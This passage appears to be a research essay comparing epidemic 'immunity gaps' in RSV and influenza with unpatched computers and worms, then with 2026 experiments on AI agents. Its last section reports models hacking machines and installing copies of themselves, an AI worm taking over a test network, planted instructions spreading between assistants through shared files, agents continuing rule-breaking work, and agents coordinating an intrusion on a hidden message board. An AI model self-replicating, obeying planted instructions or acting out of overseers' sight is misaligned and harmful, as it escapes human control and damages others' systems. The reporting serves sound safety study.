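Bents, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplex serology reveals age-specific immunodynamics of endemic respiratory pathogens*, measured antibodies in 999 children under 11 in the Seattle area between 2020 and 2022. Antibody levels fell most in one- and two-year-olds. Between 2020 and 2021, their average levels fell by 18% for RSV, about the same for one type of influenza A, and 15% to 31% for the coronaviruses that cause colds. Most levels rose again in 2022 as the viruses returned. Influenza came back later, and antibodies to it kept falling in several age groups.

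Bents and colleagues found no similar gap in adults. This evidence is weaker because they sampled adults only in 2021 and 2022 and had no earlier level for comparison. But they estimate that young children lose RSV antibodies about seven times as fast as adults do. Similarly, a Norwegian survey found that influenza antibodies fell markedly in children under five but stayed more stable in older people, and a Dutch survey found little decline in adults.

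RSV antibodies did fall in some adults, including women of childbearing age in Vancouver. This matters for newborns, who depend on antibodies from their mothers. In the Netherlands, antibodies in breast milk also fell, by a factor of 1.7 for RSV and 2.2 for influenza (*Decreased Passive Immunity to Respiratory Viruses through Human Milk*). In Japan, Ogasawara and Urashima found that fewer newborns had RSV antibodies in their umbilical cord blood during the pandemic, and linked this to a higher risk of RSV infection in infancy (*Cord blood IgG for respiratory syncytial virus and subsequent infection*). Cord blood antibodies to influenza A stayed stable.

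Not every study found a decline in RSV-neutralising antibodies. Bähre, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct seasonality and increased respiratory failure in RSV patients*, cite two analyses that found no significant change. T cells also help the body fight a virus it has encountered before, and in Vancouver, adults' T cells responded to RSV as well as they had a year earlier.

The ages of children in hospital provide separate evidence. Almost every child normally catches RSV by age two. If restrictions delayed many first infections, the children who fell ill afterwards should have been older than usual, and in many places they were. The median age of children admitted with RSV in Ontario was five to seven months before the pandemic and 11 months in 2022–23. In Korea, children aged one to six made up 48% of RSV admissions in 2019–20 and 61% in 2022–23.

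In Ontario, admissions of children aged three and four rose to 4.6 times their earlier average in 2022–23, while admissions of babies under two months rose to 1.6 times theirs. The older children had missed one or two seasons in which they might have become immune. The babies were too young to have missed any, so their increase must have had other causes, such as more infection around them and perhaps fewer antibodies from their mothers.

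Part of the increase among older children would probably have happened anyway. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for earlier trends, admissions at ages two to four were still 1.9 times the expected number (interval 1.35 to 2.66), and intensive care admissions were 3.8 times the expected number (1.9 to 7.7).

Influenza also shifted towards older children. In the Seattle area, people aged 5 to 19 accounted for 24% of hospital and emergency visits for influenza before the pandemic and 33% in 2022–23. Bents and colleagues reproduced this shift with a model in which young children lose immunity faster than everyone else, but not with one in which everyone loses it at the same rate. The two models fitted the data about equally well overall, so the shift is only modest evidence that young children lose immunity faster.

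### Other explanations

More testing could make an ordinary season look exceptional. Bähre and colleagues studied three German hospitals that had systematically tested young children with lower respiratory infections for RSV since before the pandemic. RSV cases at these hospitals did not increase. The median was 65 per hospital per season before the pandemic and 61 afterwards, and the patients' median age hardly changed.

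This suggests that extra testing explains part of the rise reported elsewhere. However, the German study included only children up to the age of two, so it would have missed the age group with the largest increase in Ontario. It also found that the share of patients needing help with breathing rose from 8.5% to 12.7%. Extra testing alone is unlikely to explain why Ontario's rate of intensive care admissions for RSV tripled, though doctors may previously have recorded some of those cases under another diagnosis.

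Changes in behaviour could have made the rebound larger or smaller. For infections to exceed their old level, more people must be susceptible, people must have more contact than before the pandemic, or the virus must spread more easily. A return to normal contact is not enough by itself. People may have socialised more than usual for a while, which would have increased infections. Park and colleagues suggest that Koreans instead kept washing their hands and wearing masks more often, which would have kept the rebound small.

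Parents' decisions also affect hospital figures. Abu-Raya, Viñeta Paramo and colleagues (2023), in *Why has the epidemiology of RSV changed during the COVID-19 pandemic?*, point out that many parents had never seen a baby with an ordinary winter virus. These parents may have sought help sooner, and gone to a hospital if they couldn't see a family doctor.

A more dangerous strain of RSV is an unlikely cause of the rebound. Researchers who sequenced 40 samples of one RSV subtype from the US surge of November 2022 found at least nine separate lineages, each with a common ancestor from between 2014 and 2016. A single new strain would have produced closely related viruses. Influenza evolves much faster, and Chen and colleagues lacked the strain data needed to separate the effects of its evolution from those of lost immunity.

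Missed vaccinations can't explain the return of RSV, because no RSV vaccine was in general use for children or pregnant women at the time. They may have contributed to influenza in Korea, where vaccination among eligible children fell from 78.5% in 2019–20 to 69.5% in 2023–24. Some children also missed routine vaccinations early in the pandemic, which could have widened the immunity gap for diseases such as whooping cough.

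Another theory is that COVID-19 damaged children's immune systems and left them more vulnerable to other viruses. Laboratory studies have found changes in immune cells that last for months after COVID-19. But New Zealand had a large increase in RSV admissions after it eased its border restrictions in April 2021, when it was still largely free of COVID-19. Australia's first RSV surge also came before COVID-19 had spread widely among its children. Few patients had both viruses at once, usually 1% to 7% in the studies Abu-Raya and colleagues reviewed.

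An immunity gap is the best single explanation for the rebound of RSV because it accounts for the surges outside the normal season, the lower antibody levels in young children and the rise in patients' ages. It probably contributed to the return of influenza too, but its effect on influenza is harder to separate from those of testing, new strains and vaccination.

### Two meanings of immunity debt

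Much of the dispute over immunity debt arises because people use the phrase for two different claims. One is that more people were susceptible to particular infections after the restrictions, because they had never caught them or their earlier immunity had faded. This is the immunity gap, and the evidence for it is fairly strong.

The other claim is that a person's immune system weakens in general if it has too few infections to fight. The paediatric infectious disease specialists who proposed the term "immunity debt" suggested that this might happen because the body's first defences lack "training" or because gut bacteria change. Abu-Raya and colleagues found no evidence that either had contributed to the return of RSV, so they prefer to speak of decreased RSV immunity in the population.

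A two-year-old who has never had RSV lacks immunity to it, as every child does before a first infection, but her immune system can still respond normally to the virus. The higher share of RSV patients in intensive care doesn't show that children's immune systems were impaired, because first infections tend to be more severe than later ones, and the rebound included an unusually large number of first infections.

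If restrictions had weakened immune systems in general, we might expect more illness of every kind afterwards, including infections caught from food or animals. Brett and Rohani found no such pattern. In New York, shigellosis returned gradually to its expected level by the end of 2022. This is only indirect evidence, since a small general weakening could be hard to detect in case reports.

The two claims also have different practical implications. If avoiding infections weakened the immune system, protecting children from them might do harm. If the problem is an immunity gap, immunisation can close it without anyone falling ill, where it is available. New preventive treatments for RSV became available from 2023, and Bähre and colleagues cite data from Spain and the United States in which high coverage reduced severe cases needing hospital care by 70% to 80%.

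## Computer worms and the supply of unpatched machines

A person who recovers from influenza is immune for a while, but a computer cleared of a worm can be reinfected within minutes. A patch, which is a software update that closes the flaw the worm exploits, makes the computer immune, and owners can install it whether or not the machine has ever been infected.

A patch fixes one flaw, so a fully patched machine becomes susceptible again when someone finds another. A patch blocks every worm that relies only on the flaw it fixes, but a worm with other ways in may still infect the machine. The second version of Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords on shared folders, for example.

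A newly discovered flaw can add millions of machines to the susceptible pool at once, and machines leave the pool when their owners patch or retire them. An infection speeds up their removal only if the infection or news of it prompts owners to patch or retire machines. If owners only clean their machines, the machines can be infected again, as in the SIS model. Infection then creates no immunity, so lost immunity cannot add to a rebound.

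### Thresholds on uneven networks

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White adapted epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991. They used a directed random graph (*Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks*, 2007), in which arrows join machines at random and each arrow points from a machine to one it can infect.

Their 1993 follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, compared models of this kind with virus incidents in a large group of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many spread too poorly to pass the epidemic threshold. Others grew more slowly than exponentially, which fits a model where people exchange software mainly within local groups.

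*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many disappeared within two months, but the rest had typical lifetimes of six to fourteen months. They lasted this long even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks of a new virus, and they infected only a tiny fraction of computers. This was puzzling because, with even mixing, a virus stays that rare only if its R0 is barely above 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if this were true of all the survivors.

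Their explanation is that some machines have far more connections than others. Let λ be the rate at which an infected machine passes the virus along each of its links, divided by the rate at which owners clean infected machines. If every machine has k links, R0 is about λk, so the virus persists when λ is above 1/k.

If the number of links varies, the best-connected machines count twice over. A machine with ten times as many links as another is about ten times as likely to catch the virus early on, and it then passes the virus to about ten times as many others. From the equations in the paper, the threshold becomes

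λ = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number. Suppose 99% of machines have five links and 1% have 105. The average is six, so on an even network the threshold would be 1/6, or about 0.17. Here it is 6/135, or about 0.04.

Scale-free networks are an extreme case. Most machines have few links, but a few hubs have so many that the mean squared number of links, ⟨k²⟩, keeps growing as the network grows, and the epidemic threshold falls towards zero. Even a virus that spreads very poorly can persist, though at a very low level. For networks with an average of six links per machine, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the infected fraction is about 2e^(−1/(3λ)) when the spreading rate λ is small. This gives about 2,500 infected machines per million at λ = 0.05 and about three per million at half that rate.

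Real networks probably do have a threshold. The largest hub in a finite network has a limited number of links, so some threshold remains. Eguíluz and Klemm found in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* that a threshold returns when machines form tight clusters, as they do on the Internet. Alun Lloyd, later a co-author of *After the honeymoon, the divorce*, pointed out in eWeek that the no-threshold result came from a model where a machine could catch the virus again after losing it.

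Patching prevents this reinfection and is most useful at the hubs. In one model described in the 2007 survey, immunising 20% of the hubs in a growing scale-free network was enough to stop a virus. A count of unpatched machines is therefore an incomplete measure of risk, because one unpatched hub may add more risk than thousands of ordinary PCs.

These results apply to viruses that spread by email or shared files. Many worms instead try Internet addresses at random, so their spread doesn't follow a network of contacts and is close to the even mixing assumed in the basic SIR model.

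### Code Red and the August return

Code Red, a worm of this kind, used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the security company eEye published on 18 June 2001. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. An early version of the worm spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. A version that chose its targets at random appeared on 19 July. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

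The worm stayed only in a machine's memory, so rebooting removed it but left the machine as vulnerable as before. On 19 July so many copies were running that some machines became infected while their owners were installing the patch.

Each infected machine tried about 11 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses every second. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, it would have infected about three others an hour at the start, or about 26 if it stayed infected for eight hours at that rate. By this rough calculation, growth would have stopped only once about 96% of the vulnerable machines had the patch. If half of the attempts failed for other reasons, the required share would still be above 90%.

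Code Red also followed a monthly schedule. It spread from the 1st to the 19th, flooded the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant. It relied on each machine's clock, so a machine set to the wrong date could keep spreading it while the others were dormant. The worm began spreading again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. Moore and colleagues think the number was lower than in July because some owners had patched their machines.

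The break in late July was a small natural experiment on whether people patch their machines while nothing is attacking them. Each day from 24 July, the researchers probed 10,000 addresses, chosen at random from those infected on 19 July, to see whether the machines still had the flaw. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The share of machines patched rose sharply, from 32% to 64%, only after the worm returned.

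Moore and colleagues conclude that people seem to respond to a known threat only after a global catastrophe. However, the study had no comparison group, and some owners may have just needed a few weeks to patch their machines. A more dangerous worm, CodeRedII, also began exploiting the same flaw on 4 August, so the rise in patching can't be attributed to Code Red alone.

The response was also uneven. By 14 August, owners had patched about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom but only 13% of those in China. Many of the machines seem to have been office desktops that their users switched off in the evening. These users probably didn't know that their machines were running a web server, so they had little reason to think that a warning about web servers applied to them.

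Even a patched share of 64% was far below what the rough calculation requires. Code Red and CodeRedII stayed at about the same level until October, when CodeRedII reached its built-in shutdown date.

Infected machines are also hard to count, because internet providers often give a machine a new address when it reconnects. A count of addresses over many days can therefore include the same machine several times. Between 2 and 16 August, Code Red attacks came from about two million addresses, but never from more than 143,000 within the same ten minutes.

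### Stopping a worm without patching machines

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to reach a particular web address and shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it that same day, and most of the spread soon stopped.

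This kill switch lowered R for WannaCry almost at once but didn't patch any machines, which makes it a very pure case of non-immunising control. An unpatched computer was safe from WannaCry only while it could reach the kill switch's address and get a response. It had no protection from other malware that used the same flaw, such as NotPetya, which caused enormous damage less than seven weeks later. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

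Conficker infections lasted long after the worm stopped being dangerous. It began to spread in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and by January 2009 a third of machines still lacked the patch. Infected machines checked 250 new web addresses every day for instructions. In early 2009, an alliance of technology companies and researchers began registering or blocking these addresses, and sent the traffic to servers that only recorded it. The criminals who ran Conficker lost control of most of the machines.

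But the worm needed no instructions to spread. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records from those servers to track infections in 62 countries and found that they typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the takeover began. Infections then declined, probably because Conficker had run out of vulnerable machines to infect, and no particular event set off the decline.

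After the peak, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. At that rate, the number of infected machines would take nearly three and a half years to fall from five million to one million. Almost a million machines were still infected six years after the patch came out.

In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the share of computers running Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it could infect. People with infected machines were therefore less likely than others to upgrade. Owners who respond quickly clean their machines first, so the machines still infected increasingly belong to people who don't.

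Infections fell no faster in countries with national campaigns to clean up infected machines, including Germany, Japan and Australia, than in countries without them. Two North American Internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer posed a direct threat. If so, the success of the takeover slowed the clean-up. They argue that ignoring it was a mistake, because a machine that still has Conficker is probably vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records. When they compared addresses day by day, which reduces errors from machines changing addresses, the overlap was 6%.

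The size of a country's peak depended heavily on software piracy. Countries with high piracy rates had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable computer as countries with low rates, after adjusting for their level of technological development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. This suggests that much ordinary patching happens without the owner noticing a threat or making a decision.

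### How long known flaws stay open now

The best current figures on patching cover flaws that attackers are already using, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in a public catalogue. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025. Exploiting vulnerabilities has also become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, compared with 13% for stolen passwords.

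Saeed Abbasi works for Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. The table gives both sets of figures and the median number of flaws per organisation, which comes from IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

| Flaws that attackers are known to use | 2024 | 2025 |
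|---|---|---|
| Share that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number to fix per organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
| Cases fixed before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |

The number of flaws open at any time is roughly the number that arrive each year multiplied by the time each one stays open. An organisation with 11 flaws a year, each open for 32 days, has about one open on an average day, and one with 16 flaws open for 43 days each has nearly two. The real numbers are probably higher, because the median time seems to leave out flaws that organisations never finished fixing.

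Patching slowed because the number of cases rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the median time to close one stayed at nine days. A full fix takes longer because an organisation has to reach every affected machine, including the ones it has forgotten about. About 9% of the cases, or 47 million, had no prospect of a fix in the near future.

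Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that automation is the answer. Qualys sells tools for automating it, and its figures can also be read less pessimistically. At the start of its four-year record, 31 million of 69 million cases (45%) were still open after 28 days. In 2025, 184 million of 527 million (35%) were. The share left open fell over the whole period, despite rising in the last year, while the number left open grew about sixfold. Some of that growth may come from a longer catalogue or from Qualys checking more machines, so it doesn't show that the average computer is six times as exposed.

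### AI-assisted discovery

Most of this deterioration happened before AI made flaws much easier to find. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before that change, and that AI-assisted discovery will probably add to the patching burden.

The people who handle reports of new software flaws are already struggling to keep up. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog so large that some programmes have had to close, including those of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in shared software.

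However, the machines were already open to attack before the flaw was found, and its discovery lets the manufacturer write a patch. Faster discovery could shrink the pool in the long run by leaving fewer unknown flaws, but in the short run publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look. Verizon, in a statement quoted by IT Brew, warns that AI is cutting the time defenders have to act from months to hours. If so, a median of 43 days leaves most organisations exposed for nearly all of the dangerous period.

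In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA responded by ordering federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowing them to put off the rest (CISA, 2026). The deadline depends on whether a flaw is exposed to the Internet, whether attackers already use it, whether they could automate an attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. Agencies must fix the riskiest flaws within three days (Nextgov, *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*, 2026).

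CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait to be fixed until the next system upgrade. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has told providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

This is probably a sensible use of limited staff. It should make it harder for a worm to spread, since a flaw that suits a worm is typically exposed, is easy to exploit automatically and gives control of the machine. But agencies will also knowingly leave many lesser flaws open for longer, and attackers can sometimes combine several of them into a serious attack.

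### Machines that can no longer get patches

When a manufacturer ends support for a product, it usually stops writing patches. The machines stay protected against old flaws, but any flaw discovered afterwards stays open until the owner replaces the machine or shields it in some other way. The longer such a machine stays in use, the more ways there are to attack it.

CISA addressed this problem in February 2026 for edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the Internet. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list their unsupported devices and have a year to replace those that were already past the end of support. CISA and its partners urged all other organisations to take the same steps, but the order doesn't bind them. It also doesn't cover home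 routers, which often stay in use for many years.

Windows 10 is a much larger case. Microsoft ended regular support in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of PCs still used it. Many of those PCs don't meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11. Owners could enrol in extended security updates, so the end of support did not expose all of the machines at once. If the pattern from Conficker holds, the last PCs running Windows 10 will belong disproportionately to people who neither enrol nor upgrade.

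### Whether a lack of attacks slows patching

The number of machines vulnerable to any single flaw falls quickly at first and then slowly. New flaws keep replacing the ones that owners have fixed, so the pool of vulnerable machines changes but doesn't empty. Neglected and unsupported machines, however, accumulate flaws and leave the pool mainly when they break or somebody throws them away.

Attacks seem to speed up patching. Code Red's return led to a rise in patching that weeks of publicity had not produced. In Abbasi's figures, organisations had fixed only 12% of cases when CISA announced that attackers were using the flaw, and 65% four weeks later. These figures exaggerate the effect, because CISA often lists a flaw as exploited soon after it becomes public, which leaves little time to fix it beforehand, and because federal agencies have to meet a deadline once it is listed.

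Other evidence shows that much patching continues regardless. Windows installs most updates automatically, and in 2025 organisations fixed nearly 64 million instances of security flaws before CISA had listed those flaws. Conficker infections kept falling by more than a third each year long after the worm's creators had abandoned it.

How much the pool would grow without attacks depends on the share of patching that attacks cause. If new vulnerable machines appear at a steady rate, owners patch or retire a fixed proportion of the pool each month, and attacks prompt a fraction f of that patching and retirement, then the pool would eventually grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f) without attacks. It would double if attacks prompt half of the patching and retirement, and grow by 11% if they prompt a tenth. In the SIR example with R0 = 5, infection accounts for four fifths of the people who leave the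 susceptible pool, so the pool could eventually grow fivefold without it.

The pool of unpatched machines would also reach its new level much sooner than a susceptible population, which births take decades to refill. If owners normally patch within weeks or months, slower patching would have nearly its full effect within a year or so. The exception is machines that nobody patches. For them it makes little difference whether attacks continue, unless an attack is bad enough to make the owner replace the machine.

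A lull in one kind of attack may not slow patching much, because a patch protects against every attacker who might use the flaw. After WannaCry's kill switch took effect, computer owners still had to worry about ransomware gangs, spies and ordinary thieves. Patching would probably slow noticeably only if most of these threats declined together, or if the worm had been using flaws that no other attacker wanted.

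## Experiments with AI agents that copy themselves or spread instructions

One patch protected a machine from Code Red, but it might not stop an AI system that plans its own attacks and can try exploiting many flaws. In 2026, several research groups built self-spreading AI threats and measured how far they got on test networks.

The experiments cover two kinds of spread. In self-copying, an AI system installs a working copy of itself or another model on a new machine, so the hosts are computers. In instruction spread, text containing an instruction passes between AI agents that are already running. Agents are AI models that can take actions such as editing files or running commands, and one becomes infected when it adopts the instruction.

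Self-copying is the more direct route to a rogue AI population, but spreading instructions could also contribute, since Crawley and Tanaka count recruited AI systems as members. Spreading instructions also requires much less storage and computing power from its hosts. One of the models copied in these experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs expensive chips, while an instruction may fit on a page.

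### Copying a model to another machine

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told AI models to take control of a second machine and install a working copy of a model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

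Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%. Because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, Opus copied a Qwen model rather than itself, so the 81% measures how well a strong model can spread a weaker one.

Both figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the rates fall to 27% and 72%. Counting them this way makes a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose rate drops from 33% to 15%.

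Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Opus 4.5, released six months later, succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. Other models have come out since, so the 81% figure is probably already out of date.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies, using a larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Excluding runs the model refused, it succeeded in 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. These rates are poor evidence that each generation was weaker than the last, because each is based on ten successes or fewer and the targets differed from step to step. The model refused 62% of runs at the first step, none at the second and 78% at the third. If refusals count as failures, the success rates are 7%, 9% and 1%, with no drop between the first two steps.

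Later copies were no worse at gaining control of their targets. They succeeded in 94% of runs at the second step and 96% at the third, compared with 64% at the first. Most failures came afterwards, during installation of the new copy.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start and then left it alone. It made three copies in a row in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when they ended the test. At a success rate of 33% per step, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so a chain this long is possible but unusual.

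The success rate alone doesn't determine the reproduction number, R, which also depends on how many targets a copy can find and attack before someone shuts it down. At 33% per attempt, a copy would need about three attempts on average to produce one new copy, and at 6% about seventeen. The experiment can't show how many attempts a copy would get outside the laboratory, because the researchers told each agent which machine to attack.

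The targets also had to have enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Few servers on the Internet have them, and Air and colleagues think finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable would be the main obstacle. They measured only whether the models could copy themselves when told to. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

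### Seven days on a network of 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, let an AI worm choose its own targets on an isolated network that imitated a company's. The network had 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. The worm used a freely available 2025 model that fits on a single GPU. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

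On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started a working copy on 20.4 of them (62% of the network). The paper reports full control of 73.8% of the network, but that figure seems to be the share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm had correctly identified a flaw.

The average run reached 5.1 generations and the longest reached seven, counting the original worm's own copies as the first generation. If the growth rate had been constant, each copy would have had to make roughly 1.5 new copies on average to reach about 20 machines in five generations. This is only a rough average over a whole run, because the worm had fewer machines left to take over as it spread.

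The worm took about five days to reach half the network, far longer than Code Red would have needed. The number of copies rose steadily, then levelled off as the worm ran into the machines hardest to attack. Only 44% of attempts to gain control succeeded, but when one copy failed, another could later try the same machine in a different way.

Three machines had flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it gained full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this doesn't need a new version for each new flaw, so new discoveries could add machines to its susceptible pool within days.

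The test network was unusually easy to spread through. Every machine had at least one usable flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw and the worm couldn't detect which ones, it would need about ten times as many attempts to make each copy.

In the main runs, the worm's copies also shared a group of GPUs that the researchers provided, so they didn't have to set up the model on the machines they captured. Guan and colleagues warn that the worm may therefore have spread faster than it would for an attacker who starts with a single suitable machine. When the researchers separately tested the worm's ability to set up the model on captured machines, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

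They also argue that surviving copies could retake machines that defenders had cleaned. This is plausible, since cleaning alone does not fix the flaw, but it was not tested because the network had no defenders.

### Measured reproduction numbers among agents

The best measurements of R come from experiments on how instructions spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't contact each other, but the people shared files and asked their assistants to read or write them. The researchers put an instruction in one file, and assistants that adopted it could copy it into files they wrote later.

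In 36 small groups of 3 to 12 people, the share of assistants that adopted the goal in the instruction ranged from 38% to 98%, depending on the AI model. The researchers then simulated three groups of 30 people for up to 60 time steps, each starting with three infected files. They traced who infected whom and counted how many others each infected assistant went on to infect.

| Model running the assistants | R for those infected in steps 0–15 | R for those infected in steps 16–30 | Assistants reached |
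|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

R started above 1 for every model and fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out, as the formula R = R0 × S/N predicts. R averaged 1.66 for the early infections, so if half the assistants were still uninfected later on, it should have been about 0.8. Some of the measured values were above that and others were below.

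These numbers are rough because each model had only three runs and 19 to 30 early infections. One assistant that infected 19 others accounts for much of Kimi-K2.6's high early figure, which would be about 1.4 without that assistant. The later figures are slightly too low because the runs ended before some assistants had finished spreading the instruction. This error is probably small, because even an assistant infected at step 30 had more than 20 steps left, and half of all transmissions happened within ten steps.

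The more serious problem is that the researchers designed the file-sharing patterns so that outbreaks would neither die out immediately nor reach everyone too easily. An early R above 1 is therefore partly a result of the design, and R in a real office could be much higher or lower.

In the main runs, a server also helped the instruction spread by restoring it to its full form in the files that assistants sent through it. In a version without the server, tested on a different model, a single starting file fully infected only 21% of assistants. Transmission failed mostly because infected assistants left the instruction out of the files they wrote.

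As in the uneven networks described earlier, a few assistants did most of the spreading. In the large groups, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections.

Files also acted as a reservoir. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and, through them, led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. In another run, a chain of infections paused for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants because its files were still in circulation. Anyone counting only newly infected assistants during that pause might have concluded that the chain had died out.

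*Share-Borne AI Virus* concludes that resetting an assistant's memory wouldn't end an outbreak, because the next infected file could infect it again. This follows from how the instruction spreads, but the experiments included no clean-up that could test it. Infected assistants kept the instruction in nearly every case, so R fell only because fewer uninfected assistants were left and no new ones joined the groups.

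### Reproduction numbers based on assumptions

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher R0. The study looked at agents on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. In 2,250 trials on a test system, an infected agent infected another agent 63% of the time. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant of five AI models to 84% for the least resistant.

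The researchers measured these success rates but had to assume how often agents meet. With five contacts per cycle, an infected agent would infect between 2.0 (5 × 0.40) and 4.2 (5 × 0.84) others in each cycle. The paper calls these numbers R0, but they cover only one cycle, whereas R0 normally counts every infection a host causes before it recovers.

That total also depends on the recovery rate. Zhang and colleagues assume that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and their equations then give an R0 of 21 to 32. A simpler calculation gives 40 to 84, by multiplying the 20 cycles an agent stays infected on average by the 2.0 to 4.2 others it would infect in each cycle if it never ran out of uninfected contacts. The two methods handle infections within a cycle differently, but both results depend mainly on the assumed contacts and clean-up.

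This R0 is more than ten times the R measured in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, probably because AgentWorm's agents are exposed to infection more often. The success rates in that study's small groups were at least as high as AgentWorm's, with 69% to 100% of uninfected assistants that read an infected file taking up its goal. But only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were infected. In the large groups, each assistant had only about six tasks in the whole simulation, while AgentWorm's agents meet five others in every cycle. A better estimate of R for real agents would therefore require data on how often they exchange files and messages.

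Cleaned agents in the AgentWorm model can be reinfected immediately, as in the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model. Infection settles at 95% to 97% of agents when operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and at 37% to 58% when they clean half. If operators then went back to cleaning 5%, infection would return to the higher level without overshooting it, as in any SIS model.

Contact rates are also missing from *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, ask how a rare failure in one agent could spread to many. In their account, an agent occasionally breaks a rule without outside prompting, other agents see its work and continue it, and some later correct themselves.

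They tested the middle step in 20 scenarios. Four AI models took a harmful action in 0% to 5% of cases when given ordinary tasks, and in 40% to 95% of cases when they had to continue unfinished work that was already breaking a rule. The models were also more likely to cause harm when continuing such work than when asked directly for the same harmful action.

In the simplest version of their model, R0 is the average number of agents that receive work from an affected agent before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the behaviour. If that chance were between 40% and 95%, R0 would exceed 1 once an affected agent passed its work to an average of between 1.1 and 2.5 others. But Wu and colleagues measured only one handover, and a model that carries out a harmful action may not pass the behaviour on. They say that R0 can't be calculated from their results, and that experiments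 on groups of agents are still needed to measure contact and recovery rates.

A 2026 incident prompted the work by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an outside investigation that Wu and colleagues cite, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The incident shows that many agents can coordinate to do harm outside an experiment, but not that this behaviour spread from one agent to another. The agents may have found the board independently or received the same information at the start.

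### Whether agents become immune

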